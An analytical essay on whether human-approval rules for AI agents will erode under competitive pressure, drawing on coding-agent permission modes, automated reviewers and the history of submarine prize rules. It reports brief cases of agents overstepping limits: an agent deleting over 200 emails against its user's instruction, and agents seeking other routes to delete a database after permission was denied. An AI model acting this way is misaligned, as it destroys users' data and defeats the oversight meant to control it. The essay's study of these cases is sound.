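# Will Human Confirmation Requirements for AI Agents Erode under Competitive Pressure?

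## What confirmation rules require and how a rule can erode

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to complete a task, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. A confirmation requirement is a rule that a person must approve an agent's action before the agent carries it out. Software companies build such rules into their products, employers adopt them as policy, and governments have begun to write them into law. The rules slow work down because the agent must wait for a response, and a competitor whose agents don't wait may gain an advantage.

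IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's technology regulator, includes an example from CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Before backing up a database, the agent stops and shows the engineer the command, a dense line of code that copies the database and compresses the copy. A plain explanation beside it says that the agent will save the backup under today's date, will need the database password, and will not change the original. The engineer then approves or refuses. An approval can also cover later actions. Approval of a file edit lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command.

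The engineer is also responsible for the decision, at least if Tencent has the same policy as its competitors. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code can ask for approval in much the same way, told users in its August 2026 documentation that they were responsible for checking that proposed commands were safe before approving them. That is a lot of responsibility for someone who may understand a command only through the agent's own explanation of it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, describes the same difficulty. Users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and the more requests they get, the less thought they give each one.

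The standard warning about such rules is the history of the naval prize rules, which required a submarine to stop a merchant ship, search it and make its crew safe before sinking it. Governments widely accepted these rules, but navies abandoned them in both world wars. A confirmation requirement similarly makes whoever obeys it pause before an act that may be irreversible, while a rival may not pause.

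### Approving an action and approving a plan

A chatbot produces text and leaves the user to act on it, so Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots." He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. He asks when and how often the agent would have to come back for the user's consent.

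The strictest rule is per-action approval, which requires a person to approve every action. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close. The agent can read files in its working folder and run a fixed set of harmless commands without asking, but it asks before most actions that edit files, run other commands or reach the network.

Under plan approval, a person approves the agent's plan once, and the agent then carries out the steps without asking. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan but ordinarily edits nothing until the user accepts it. According to Anthropic, the user can then review every edit by hand or let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second AI model checks its actions. Only the auto mode option replaces the user's approval of each step with approval of the plan.

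Approval of a plan can include hard limits. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so the director can limit the agent's actions without seeing most of the individual steps.

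### In, on and out of the loop

In writing on automation, the "loop" is the cycle in which a system decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval before it acts, on the loop if they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they take no part at the time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. If the user is an "approver", the agent stops when it needs a password and again to confirm the report's format, so the user is in the loop. If the user is an "observer", the agent doesn't stop for input, and the user is on the loop, with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a company that leaves people out of the loop by using software to scan job applications and video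 interviews and reject candidates without any human review.

Both versions of Feng and colleagues' example use the same model, tools and request. They conclude that autonomy is a decision developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. If they are right, developers have to choose to reduce human involvement, and it doesn't happen just because agents improve. Competition matters because it affects that choice.

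A person can also be removed from the approval step by accident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue sent it messages ordering it to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and eventually had to run to the computer. Dataconomy attributed the failure to the volume of the inbox, which triggered a technical process that removed her instruction.

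Anthropic warns of a similar weakness in Claude Code. When the software condenses a long conversation, it can drop the message in which the user set a limit, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to add a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode. Yue's case involved no competitive pressure and was more a malfunction than an example of erosion, but it shows how weak a rule is when it exists only in a chat message.

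### Who imposes the rule and who can switch it off

A product's default setting is a little stronger. In Claude Code, users can leave Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut, and the prompt to confirm a command may include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organization. Anthropic sets the default, and in current versions most interactive sessions start in auto mode. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, though their users can switch too.

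Staff cannot switch off an employer's policy, but management can drop it whenever it wants. Outsiders may struggle to find out whether a policy exists. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that, after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, citing an internal email obtained by the Financial Times. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI.

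A statute is harder to remove because a legislature has to repeal it, not a user or a company, although regulators and courts can narrow its reach. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for some systems. Where no law requires a person, they observe, the technology can discourage having one. Their examples are high-frequency trading and defensive cybersecurity, where participants compete on speed.

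Treaties such as the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic bind governments. That convention assumes that a vehicle has a driver, presumably a human one, though its drafters were probably not thinking of AI. A government can't rewrite a treaty alone, but it can leave the treaty or stop obeying it, and the other governments may have few ways to respond.

### Four forms of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a rule's effect, and it can happen while the text of the rule stays exactly as it was. It takes four forms: repeal, exemption, hollowing out and replacement. To tell them apart, take one action that the rule used to cover and ask:

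1. Does any safeguard still apply to this action? If not, either the whole rule has gone (repeal), or the rule stands for other actions and no longer reaches this one (exemption).
2. If a safeguard applies, is it a person's approval? If software, a log or a spending cap does the job now, that is replacement.
3. If a person still approves, would they refuse a bad request? If they would say yes to whatever appeared on the screen, the rule is hollow.

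A user who starts Claude Code in bypass mode repeals the rule for that session, except for a short list of actions that trigger a prompt or a refusal in every mode. Exemptions weaken the rule more gradually, because each time a user tells the agent to allow a command from then on, the rule covers fewer actions. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. An organization that keeps raising that amount can exempt nearly every payment without deciding to drop the rule.

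Hollowing out is the hardest form to detect, because the records look perfect. IMDA proposes two warning signs: reviewers rarely reject or change what the agent proposes, and they answer very fast. Neither sign is conclusive, because an agent that seldom makes mistakes would also have a low rejection rate, and a reviewer who knows the work well may answer fast. A more direct test would be to insert a request that should be rejected and see whether the reviewer catches it.

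From the day it takes effect, a law requiring human confirmation can let a company comply fully without checking anything. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions as "in the loop", because laws so often put someone there without making sure that they can do the job.

### Why replacement is the disputed case

Few people would deny that repeal and hollowing out lose something, but replacement may still serve the rule's purpose even though it removes the person. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses an automated reviewer, a second AI system that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. By default the reviewer blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and merging code that no human has approved, among many other things. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes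 back to asking the user.

People who see the confirmation rule as a way to prevent damage may think auto mode works as well as review by a tired engineer, or better. Read literally, though, the rule requires a person's approval, and no person approved the action. Anthropic tells users that auto mode does not guarantee safety and is not a replacement for review of sensitive operations.

The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing what the approval was for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, some of which, such as protecting jobs, have little to do with how agents compete. People mostly want confirmation rules for four purposes: catching errors, establishing who is responsible, slowing escalation, and keeping authority with humans.

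The most obvious purpose of a confirmation requirement is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused people of fraud and began to seize their tax refunds and wages without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. The 44% error rate also suggests that reviewers can let many errors through.

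A confirmation rule also assigns responsibility by ensuring that an identifiable person made the decision. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one human, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, since otherwise nobody has a reason to prevent it. But a rule can make someone responsible without helping them catch errors. US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before impact. No driver can prevent a collision in that time, but the driver was formally in charge when it happened. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for people who take the blame in this way.

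Requiring human confirmation can slow escalation, which matters where automated systems react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the risks of high-frequency trading or its advantage over slower methods. The approver would not need to judge trades better than the software does, because the requirement works by slowing trading down.

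The last purpose, keeping authority with people, does not depend on accuracy or speed. Some argue that letting a machine decide something as serious as a prison sentence fails to respect the person affected, even when the decision is correct. Human authority also has a practical benefit, because a human can give reasons that the person affected can contest. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved.

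A substitute can meet one of these purposes and fail another. An automated reviewer may catch errors well, but it adds very little delay, and nobody can sue or dismiss it, so responsibility has to fall on the user or a company. Shavit and colleagues propose a log of the agent's actions as a lighter alternative to approval. A log helps establish who allowed an action, but it comes too late to stop one, so they would keep approval for irreversible actions. A compulsory waiting period could slow escalation even with no person present. Terminal 3's payroll credential leaves much of the authority with the director, though she would not notice a wrong payment within her limits. Approval by a bored engineer who accepts everything still establishes, to some extent, who is responsible.

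Competition can also weaken the substitute. Shavit and colleagues point out that if the same model has to check everything the agent writes, running the system may cost twice as much or more. They expected this to tempt companies in competitive markets to minimize monitoring and undercut each other on price. A smaller model would be a cheaper reviewer, but the agent might misbehave in ways it can't reliably catch.

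## Three views on whether confirmation rules will last

Writers on this question fall roughly into three camps. Pessimists expect competition to destroy confirmation rules. Reformers think well-drafted rules can survive it. A third group, mostly at software companies, wants to replace approval of individual actions because they think it catches too few problems. Pessimists and reformers write mainly about weapons, so their arguments don't always apply to an agent that edits code or sends invoices.

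### The rules will fall

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of technology and security, based his warning on the submarine. Lin (2017) wrote that navies had ignored humanitarian restrictions when observing them made the navies less effective in combat. He thought it "not unimaginable" that the laws of war would go the same way once AI-enabled weapons were everywhere. Applied to confirmation rules, the argument runs:

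1. In a serious contest, the parties drop restraints that make them less effective.
2. Waiting for a person makes an AI system less effective.
3. So in a serious contest, the parties will stop waiting for a person.

Lin himself was writing about the laws of war in general, and he said only that they might fail. The claim that waiting makes a system less effective also needs separate support.

The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018) supports this view with the example of missile defense. Requiring an operator to authorize each shot slows the response, even if the operator simply accepts whatever the machine recommends. When several missiles are coming in, some faster than sound, nobody can process the information in time. Having a person only watch and veto helps little, because the veto will often come too late. The US Navy recognized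 this decades ago and gave Aegis, its shipboard combat system, an autonomous mode.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the tempo of war might come to exceed what humans can manage, though perhaps not for several decades. He described a possible tipping point after which people would have to be completely out of the loop. This frightens him, partly because nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

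Bode and Huelss (2017), who cite Lin, suggest that parties can drop a burdensome restraint they had agreed to without anyone deciding to repeal it. Militaries have internal standards for doing a job properly, which Bode and Huelss call procedural norms, and these mostly reward efficiency. A weapon that needs no human decision may react faster and last longer, so officers who are only trying to do their jobs well have a reason to remove the human. When procedural norms prevail over legal and ethical ones, Bode and Huelss expect the latter to "yield or adapt". Supporters of the weapons may even argue that removing the human is more ethical, since a machine feels no fear or anger and might obey the law better than a soldier does.

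Their British example looks a lot like hollowing out. The UK government insisted that its weapons would always be under human control, but it meant that a person would be involved in "setting appropriate parameters". Bode and Huelss ask whether a programmer writing the weapon's algorithm would count. If so, the government could remove everyone who approves a shot and still keep its promise.

The National Interest's writer would openly accept something close to that. Under the proposal, called "human-starts-the-loop," a person sets the conditions for an attack and activates the weapon, which then acts without further approval. The writer thinks "out of the loop" is a bad name for this, because people still design, program and position the weapon. Such weapons date back to at least 1979, when the United States fielded the Captor mine, a torpedo anchored to the seabed that launched itself when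 its sensors confirmed a target in range. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is plan approval with hard limits, like the payroll credential at Terminal 3.

The proposal applies only to time-critical engagements. The writer still wants a human in the loop for drone strikes, where operators have minutes or hours to decide. So even someone who accepts the pessimists' premises can expect confirmation to last wherever speed isn't decisive. How far their argument applies to commercial agents depends on how much of those agents' work is as time-critical as missile defense. I would guess most of it isn't, but the work of a trading agent or a defensive cybersecurity agent might come close.

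The claim that contestants drop restraints that hold them back is also too strong as a general law. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted, though a pessimist could reply that armies never had much use for them. Lin is pessimistic too, but he has not given up on rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) proposed five principles for using AI responsibly in the nuclear enterprise, which would make little sense if he thought every restraint would fail.

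### Well-made rules can hold

US Army Colonel Ryan Bell (2025) uses the same submarine example in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the Army War College, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He draws two warnings from it. The first, which Lin also draws, is that the pressures of war can lead nations to abandon established norms in the name of military necessity. The second is that vague principles cannot regulate a transformative weapon. Bell says the treaties between the world wars failed partly because they lacked clear operational definitions, accountability and transparency.

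Because drafters can fix a vague rule but can do little about the pressures of war, Bell wants rules that define exactly what is permitted and that others can verify. He considers the current US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" dangerously ambiguous, and would define "meaningful human control" instead. Under this definition, commanders and operators would have to understand the situation and the system's limits, follow its reasoning, and be able to override it or abort the mission in time. The system would have to behave predictably, and the commander who authorized its use would be accountable for what it did.

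Bell then grades the controls by how much the weapon does alone, using drones as his example:

- A human-supervised drone needs explicit human authorization for each engagement. Bell prefers this kind.
- A semi-autonomous drone may engage targets within limits that its operators have set in advance, while they keep watch. It needs restrictive rules of engagement written into its software.
- A fully autonomous drone selects and engages targets with no further human input. Bell wants a strong presumption against using it.

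Bell would also allow more autonomy in large-scale combat, where combatants are easier to tell apart, than in a crowded city. He would worry much less about a drone that navigates by itself than about one that chooses its own targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly calls for distinct rules for weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

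The difficult case is a drone that has lost contact with its operators. A rule that requires approval for every engagement would make it useless just when a commander may most want it to act alone. Bell thinks the drone should generally not engage, but he would allow exceptions for specific contingencies that commanders have vetted beforehand, within limits of place and time, and with a fail-safe such as returning to base or deactivating itself. A pessimist would probably point to these exceptions, because jamming may be so common in a war between two capable armies that they cover much of the fighting.

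Bell also answers the objection that restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage against adversaries who accept no limits. He argues that a race to remove controls would produce brittle, unpredictable weapons that an enemy could easily fool and that might escalate a conflict by accident. He expects the most effective military AI to combine humans and machines well, and he argues that this requires the trust and transparency his rules would bring.

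I think this reply matters more than the definitions. If human control makes weapons better, a military gives up little by keeping it, and Lin's argument fails. If Bell is wrong about that, a precise definition mainly makes it easier to see when someone has broken the rule.

The wording of the prize rules gives another reason for doubt. The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* quotes Article 22 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, which restated the rules and excepted only ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lawyers could argue about what counted as resistance, but the main requirement was clear enough, and navies still abandoned it. Bell's other remedies, verification and accountability, may matter more than clarity.

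Bell and the National Interest's writer also disagree about land mines. The writer treats a mine as proof that even a crude autonomous weapon has human input, because someone chose the trigger weight and decided where to bury it. Bell sees mines as a warning against any weapon that escapes human control after deployment. A soldier may have had good reasons for placing a mine, but years later it can be set off by a child as well as by another soldier. Both descriptions are accurate, and plan approval for AI agents has the same problem, because circumstances can change after a person has approved sensible limits and while the agent is still working.

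An essay in E-International Relations argues that restraint often comes after a weapon's first use, as it did with chemical weapons, and that it took two world wars to constrain submarine warfare effectively. Surface ships could keep the old duty to pick up survivors, but submarines could not, because doing so left them exposed and they had no room aboard. Technology "tipped the scales" toward necessity and away from humanity, according to the essay. On this reading, confirmation rules might collapse at first and return later in a form that suits the technology, though people could be harmed in the meantime. The evidence for the later restraint is also weaker than it looks, since no navy has fought a comparable submarine campaign against merchant shipping since 1945.

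The essayist is much less optimistic about the human in the loop. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. It affects experts as well as novices, and training doesn't prevent it. The essayist also cites the US military's use of "Bugsplat", software that estimated civilian deaths from planned airstrikes. At the start of the 2003 Iraq War, General Tommy Franks approved all 30 proposed raids, although the software predicted more than 30 civilian deaths in each of 22 of them.

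The essayist uses this case to argue that software lets commanders treat ethical care as a formality. But the case doesn't fit automation bias very well, because Franks had the alarming estimates and went ahead anyway. Even if a confirmation rule guarantees that a person makes the decision, that person may not want to stop.

### Per-action approval should be replaced

Software companies have their own reasons for doubting the approver. Anthropic gave its version in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, when it began replacing most permission prompts with an automated reviewer. The argument goes roughly like this:

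1. An approval protects the user only if the user reads the request and would refuse a dangerous one.
2. Coding agents make dozens or hundreds of requests a day, most of them harmless, so approving them becomes a habit.
3. An automated reviewer can check every action without getting tired.
4. So for most work, an automated reviewer protects the user at least as well as the prompts did, and interrupts far less.

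Anthropic tested these claims on its own users and on paid testers, and says the results support them. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, so the argument now applies well beyond programmers.

Convenience is also part of the case. In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called asking permission each time a safe default, but said it stopped users from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers had responded by turning off permission checks. If people do this when prompts annoy them, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often no check at all.

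Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, similarly argues that people who approve an agent's actions stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, until eventually someone misses a real emergency. He expects that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

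Brandwine instead relies on "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. Amazon also bans some destructive actions outright, limits each agent's privileges, and adjusts its permissions to the task.

These limits can fail in odd ways. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, keep trying to delete and recreate it. An agent that learns it lacks permission may look for another way to delete the database. He says it works much better to explain that the deletion would disrupt a live system. He also points out that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail, and agents don't. This seems to me a real weakness in the case for replacement, because holding people responsible afterward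 may make them more careful when they deploy an agent, but it has no effect on the agent while it is running.

Other companies have moved in the same direction, though their positions differ. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, described a shift in cybersecurity from a human in the loop to an AI-led defense that humans oversee (a human "on the loop"). IBM objects that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering" and wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development. Its objection concerns who takes the blame, so a company could address it and still keep every approval prompt.

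Some firms still defend human checks. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, said systems should have built-in checkpoints for human judgment, and George Lee of Goldman Sachs said the bank used human "checkers", especially for sensitive workflows. Stefano Soatto of Amazon Web Services replied, in effect, that people aren't always trustworthy either. These positions are compatible if the checkpoints are few and people take them seriously. The argument about tired approvers applies mainly to frequent, routine prompts, and much less to asking a person once before an irreversible payment.

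A pessimist could say that auto mode erodes the confirmation requirement, even if Anthropic has a good reason for it. Anthropic could answer that the prompts had stopped working before it replaced them. Both could be right, because a requirement can erode by first becoming ineffective and then being replaced. Competition clearly plays a part, since Brandwine says that Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". One way to separate the motives would be to check whether companies keep the approvals that people read carefully. A company that cares only about wasted attention should keep them, while one that mainly wants speed would be tempted to drop them too.

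### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about a broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for auto mode, but on a much larger scale. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

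Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

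Mills also reviewed earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. He argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. Amodei offered this as a reason to act, whereas Lin offers a similar premise as a warning.

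Amodei replied the same day. He denied believing that people should "surrender human free will", writing that "it's absurd to suggest that I do", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Even for tasks, he thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to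 AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

He also complained that his rivals repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in her follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

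Amodei has a point, at least about confirmation rules. OpenAI's leader speaks up for human agency, but the company also offers an automated reviewer, the Auto-review mode in its coding agent, Codex. But Amodei's own distinction doesn't protect confirmation rules either. Approving a shell command is part of completing a task, so he could drop every such prompt without contradicting anything he said about democracy.

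The distinction is also harder to apply than it sounds. Michigan's unemployment software was both completing a task and exercising the power of the state. Castro mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics. That could happen if people delegated one sensible task after another, even if nobody handed over a government.

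### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much human authority is worth when a machine would decide better. Much of the rest is about five questions that evidence could help answer.

In explaining why the submarine rules failed, Lin emphasizes lost combat effectiveness, Bell adds vague drafting and weak enforcement, and the E-International Relations essayist points to a duty that submarines could not safely perform. If the rules failed because obeying them took away the submarine's advantage or endangered its crew, better wording would not have saved them. The parallel with AI agents would hold only where waiting for a person to confirm an action does similar damage.

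**How much harm does waiting do?** A delay of a few seconds can let an incoming missile destroy a ship, while an engineer who returns from lunch to find an agent waiting for confirmation has lost an hour. Delays too small to matter in one task may also add up to a serious disadvantage across thousands. Bell's claim that human control improves a weapon is also relevant, because competition gives little reason to drop a rule whose benefits outweigh its delays.

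How much protection a confirmation prompt provides depends on whether approvers actually check the requests. If they rarely do, removing the prompt loses little protection, whatever the company's motive. If they check well when requests are rare and important, the argument for an automated reviewer applies only to routine actions, and people would still approve the important ones.

A competitor may accept the burden of human confirmation if its rivals accept it too. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons shows how quickly that bargain could end once one side suspects the other of cheating. Bell wants states to disclose their programs and keep auditable records, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a person approved a particular strike or line of code.

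**Can an outside authority enforce the rule?** Bell calls for international enforcement, but most of what he proposes is disclosure and record-keeping, and a country at war may ignore both. Companies, by contrast, can be fined by governments and held liable by courts. That could make civilian confirmation rules much more durable than the prize rules were, provided that regulators can tell a real approval from a reflexive click.

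## Why the submarine rules failed

In 1930, the United States, France, Italy, Japan and the British Commonwealth signed the London Naval Treaty. Article 22 held submarines to the same law as surface warships. Before sinking a merchant ship, or leaving it unable to sail, a captain had to put the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers "in a place of safety". The ship's lifeboats counted only if land, or another vessel able to take people aboard, was close enough to keep the people in them safe in the sea and weather at the time. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

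Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit, and the same five governments confirmed it in a protocol that November. Germany joined within three weeks and 34 other states followed, as Wilson recounts in *The Submarine and Place of Safety* (1941). Wilson thought the rule required people to be about as safe as they had been aboard their own ship. He doubted that a submarine would qualify, so a captain who crowded survivors into his own boat might still have broken the rule.

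The drafters did leave one gap by never defining a merchant ship. An Italian delegate had asked for a definition at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. Mallison and Mallison report in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* that Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, answered that no term in international law was better understood. The lawyers who drafted the 1930 text noted that a ship taking part in hostilities could lose its protection, but they didn't say what taking part meant. This became a serious problem once merchant ships carried guns.

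### What obeying meant for a submarine

Suppose a submarine captain sights a lone freighter and means to follow the rules:

1. He surfaces and orders the freighter to stop. He has now lost surprise, and the freighter's crew can shoot at him, ram him or radio for help.
2. He waits on the surface while someone inspects the papers and the cargo.
3. If the cargo justifies a capture, the usual course is to put a prize crew aboard, meaning sailors who take the ship to a friendly port. A submarine can rarely spare them.
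4. That leaves sinking the freighter, but first he has to make its people safe, and he has no room for them.
5. If neither land nor another ship is close enough to make the lifeboats safe, he has to let the freighter go.

A cruiser had the men, the space and the guns to do all this at little risk. Surfacing alone put a submarine in danger. Otto Kranzbühler, the German naval lawyer who later defended Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, pointed out that a single shell was nearly always fatal to a submarine but usually did a merchant ship little harm. Fenrick quotes his argument at length in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* and thinks parts of it are better than the tribunal's analysis.

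Admiral John Fisher, a retired head of the Royal Navy, foresaw the problem in a memorandum he gave to the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, in February 1914, before the First World War. He argued that a submarine had no spare men to crew a captured ship and no space for prisoners, so "there is nothing a submarine can do except sink her capture" (extracts held by the Churchill Archives Centre). Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, found it inconceivable that a civilized power would do this. Bonar Law, a member of the War Cabinet, later told Parliament that Fisher's paper had gone personally to Asquith and Churchill but not to the Admiralty's board or the defence committee (Hansard, 1918).

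Fisher based his prediction on the design of the submarine, while Churchill relied on the character of governments. Fisher was proved right within a year, which suggests that people can sometimes identify a rule that will fail before anyone breaks it.

### The first collapse, 1915 to 1917

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone and threatened to destroy every enemy merchant ship there. It was responding to the British blockade and to Britain's declaration of a war zone in the North Sea. John Abbatiello, writing for 1914-1918-online, says that thirty operational U-boats (German submarines) at first sank about two ships a day. On 7 May a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* and killed 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. When the US protested, Germany replied, correctly, that the ship carried contraband. In August another U-boat attacked the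 *Arabic* and killed three more Americans. The US government threatened to break off relations, and Germany gave way. It forbade attacks on passenger liners, returned to the prize rules in the North Sea, and sent its submarines to hunt merchant ships mainly in the Mediterranean.

The German navy tried again on 1 March 1916 with 52 boats, this time on the grounds that many merchant ships now carried guns. On 24 March a U-boat torpedoed the *Sussex* and injured three Americans. The United States threatened war, and a month later the German government ordered the navy back to the prize rules. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the main German fleet, was disgusted. He recalled his U-boats and used them to support the fleet instead. He apparently thought a submarine bound by the prize rules was hardly worth sending against merchant ships.

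After returning to the rules, Germany kept to them for about nine months, mainly because it feared American entry into the war. By the end of 1916, with the armies deadlocked, its naval leaders had calculated that they could do without American neutrality. They reasoned that if U-boats sank 600,000 tons of British shipping a month for six months, Britain would have to surrender before American troops could make a difference. The last campaign began on 1 February 1917 with 105 boats.

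The United States declared war on 6 April. By German figures, U-boats sank an average of about 636,000 tons a month from February to July, including neutral ships and those of Britain's allies, but Britain didn't surrender. In late April it began sailing merchant ships in convoys, which were harder to find than scattered ships and much more dangerous to attack. Germany had broken the rule, gained a powerful enemy and failed to win. The competitive pressure to drop a rule depends on what leaders expect to gain, and their expectations can be badly wrong.

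### The second collapse, 1939 to 1941

Governments spent much of the interwar period trying to restore the rule. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reports that the American delegation in Washington received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints on submarines and 4,000 opposing them. The delegates drafted a treaty under which a submarine that couldn't follow the rules had to let the merchant ship go, and a captain who broke them could face trial as if for piracy. France refused to ratify the treaty, and it never took effect. Governments made their second attempt with the London text of 1930.

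Germany began the Second World War under that text. Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, testified that their guide was a German Prize Ordinance taken almost literally from the 1936 protocol, as the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by PHDN, a French history site, records. Three American naval officers who attended his trial agreed that Germany had started this way. Their report, the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, describes German conduct in the first weeks as not bad, apart from the sinking of the liner *Athenia*, which a U-boat captain had mistaken for an armed cruiser. But new orders soon removed the protection from one kind of ship after another:

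- 21 September 1939: U-boats may attack any ship, even a neutral one, that sails the English Channel at night without lights.
- 24 September: they may attack at once any ship that uses its radio when told to stop. A later order adds ships that use it on sighting a submarine.
- 17 October: they may attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. Passenger liners keep some protection until 17 November, when armed ones lose it.
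- 24 November: Germany warns neutral countries that their ships are no longer safe around Britain and the French coast.
- 1 January 1940: U-boats may attack Greek ships around the British Isles, and ships of every nationality in part of the Bristol Channel.
- 6 January: they may attack all ships in a defined area of the North Sea.
- 18 January: they may sink all ships near enemy coasts wherever Germany can pretend that a mine was responsible, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships.

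Captains in the mined waters were ordered to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and then to falsify their logs, so that Germany could tell neutral governments that their ships had hit mines. Around the turn of the year, Dönitz also told his captains not to pick up survivors or concern themselves with the lifeboats. After four and a half months of exemptions, little of the rule was left, although Germany had never renounced the protocol.

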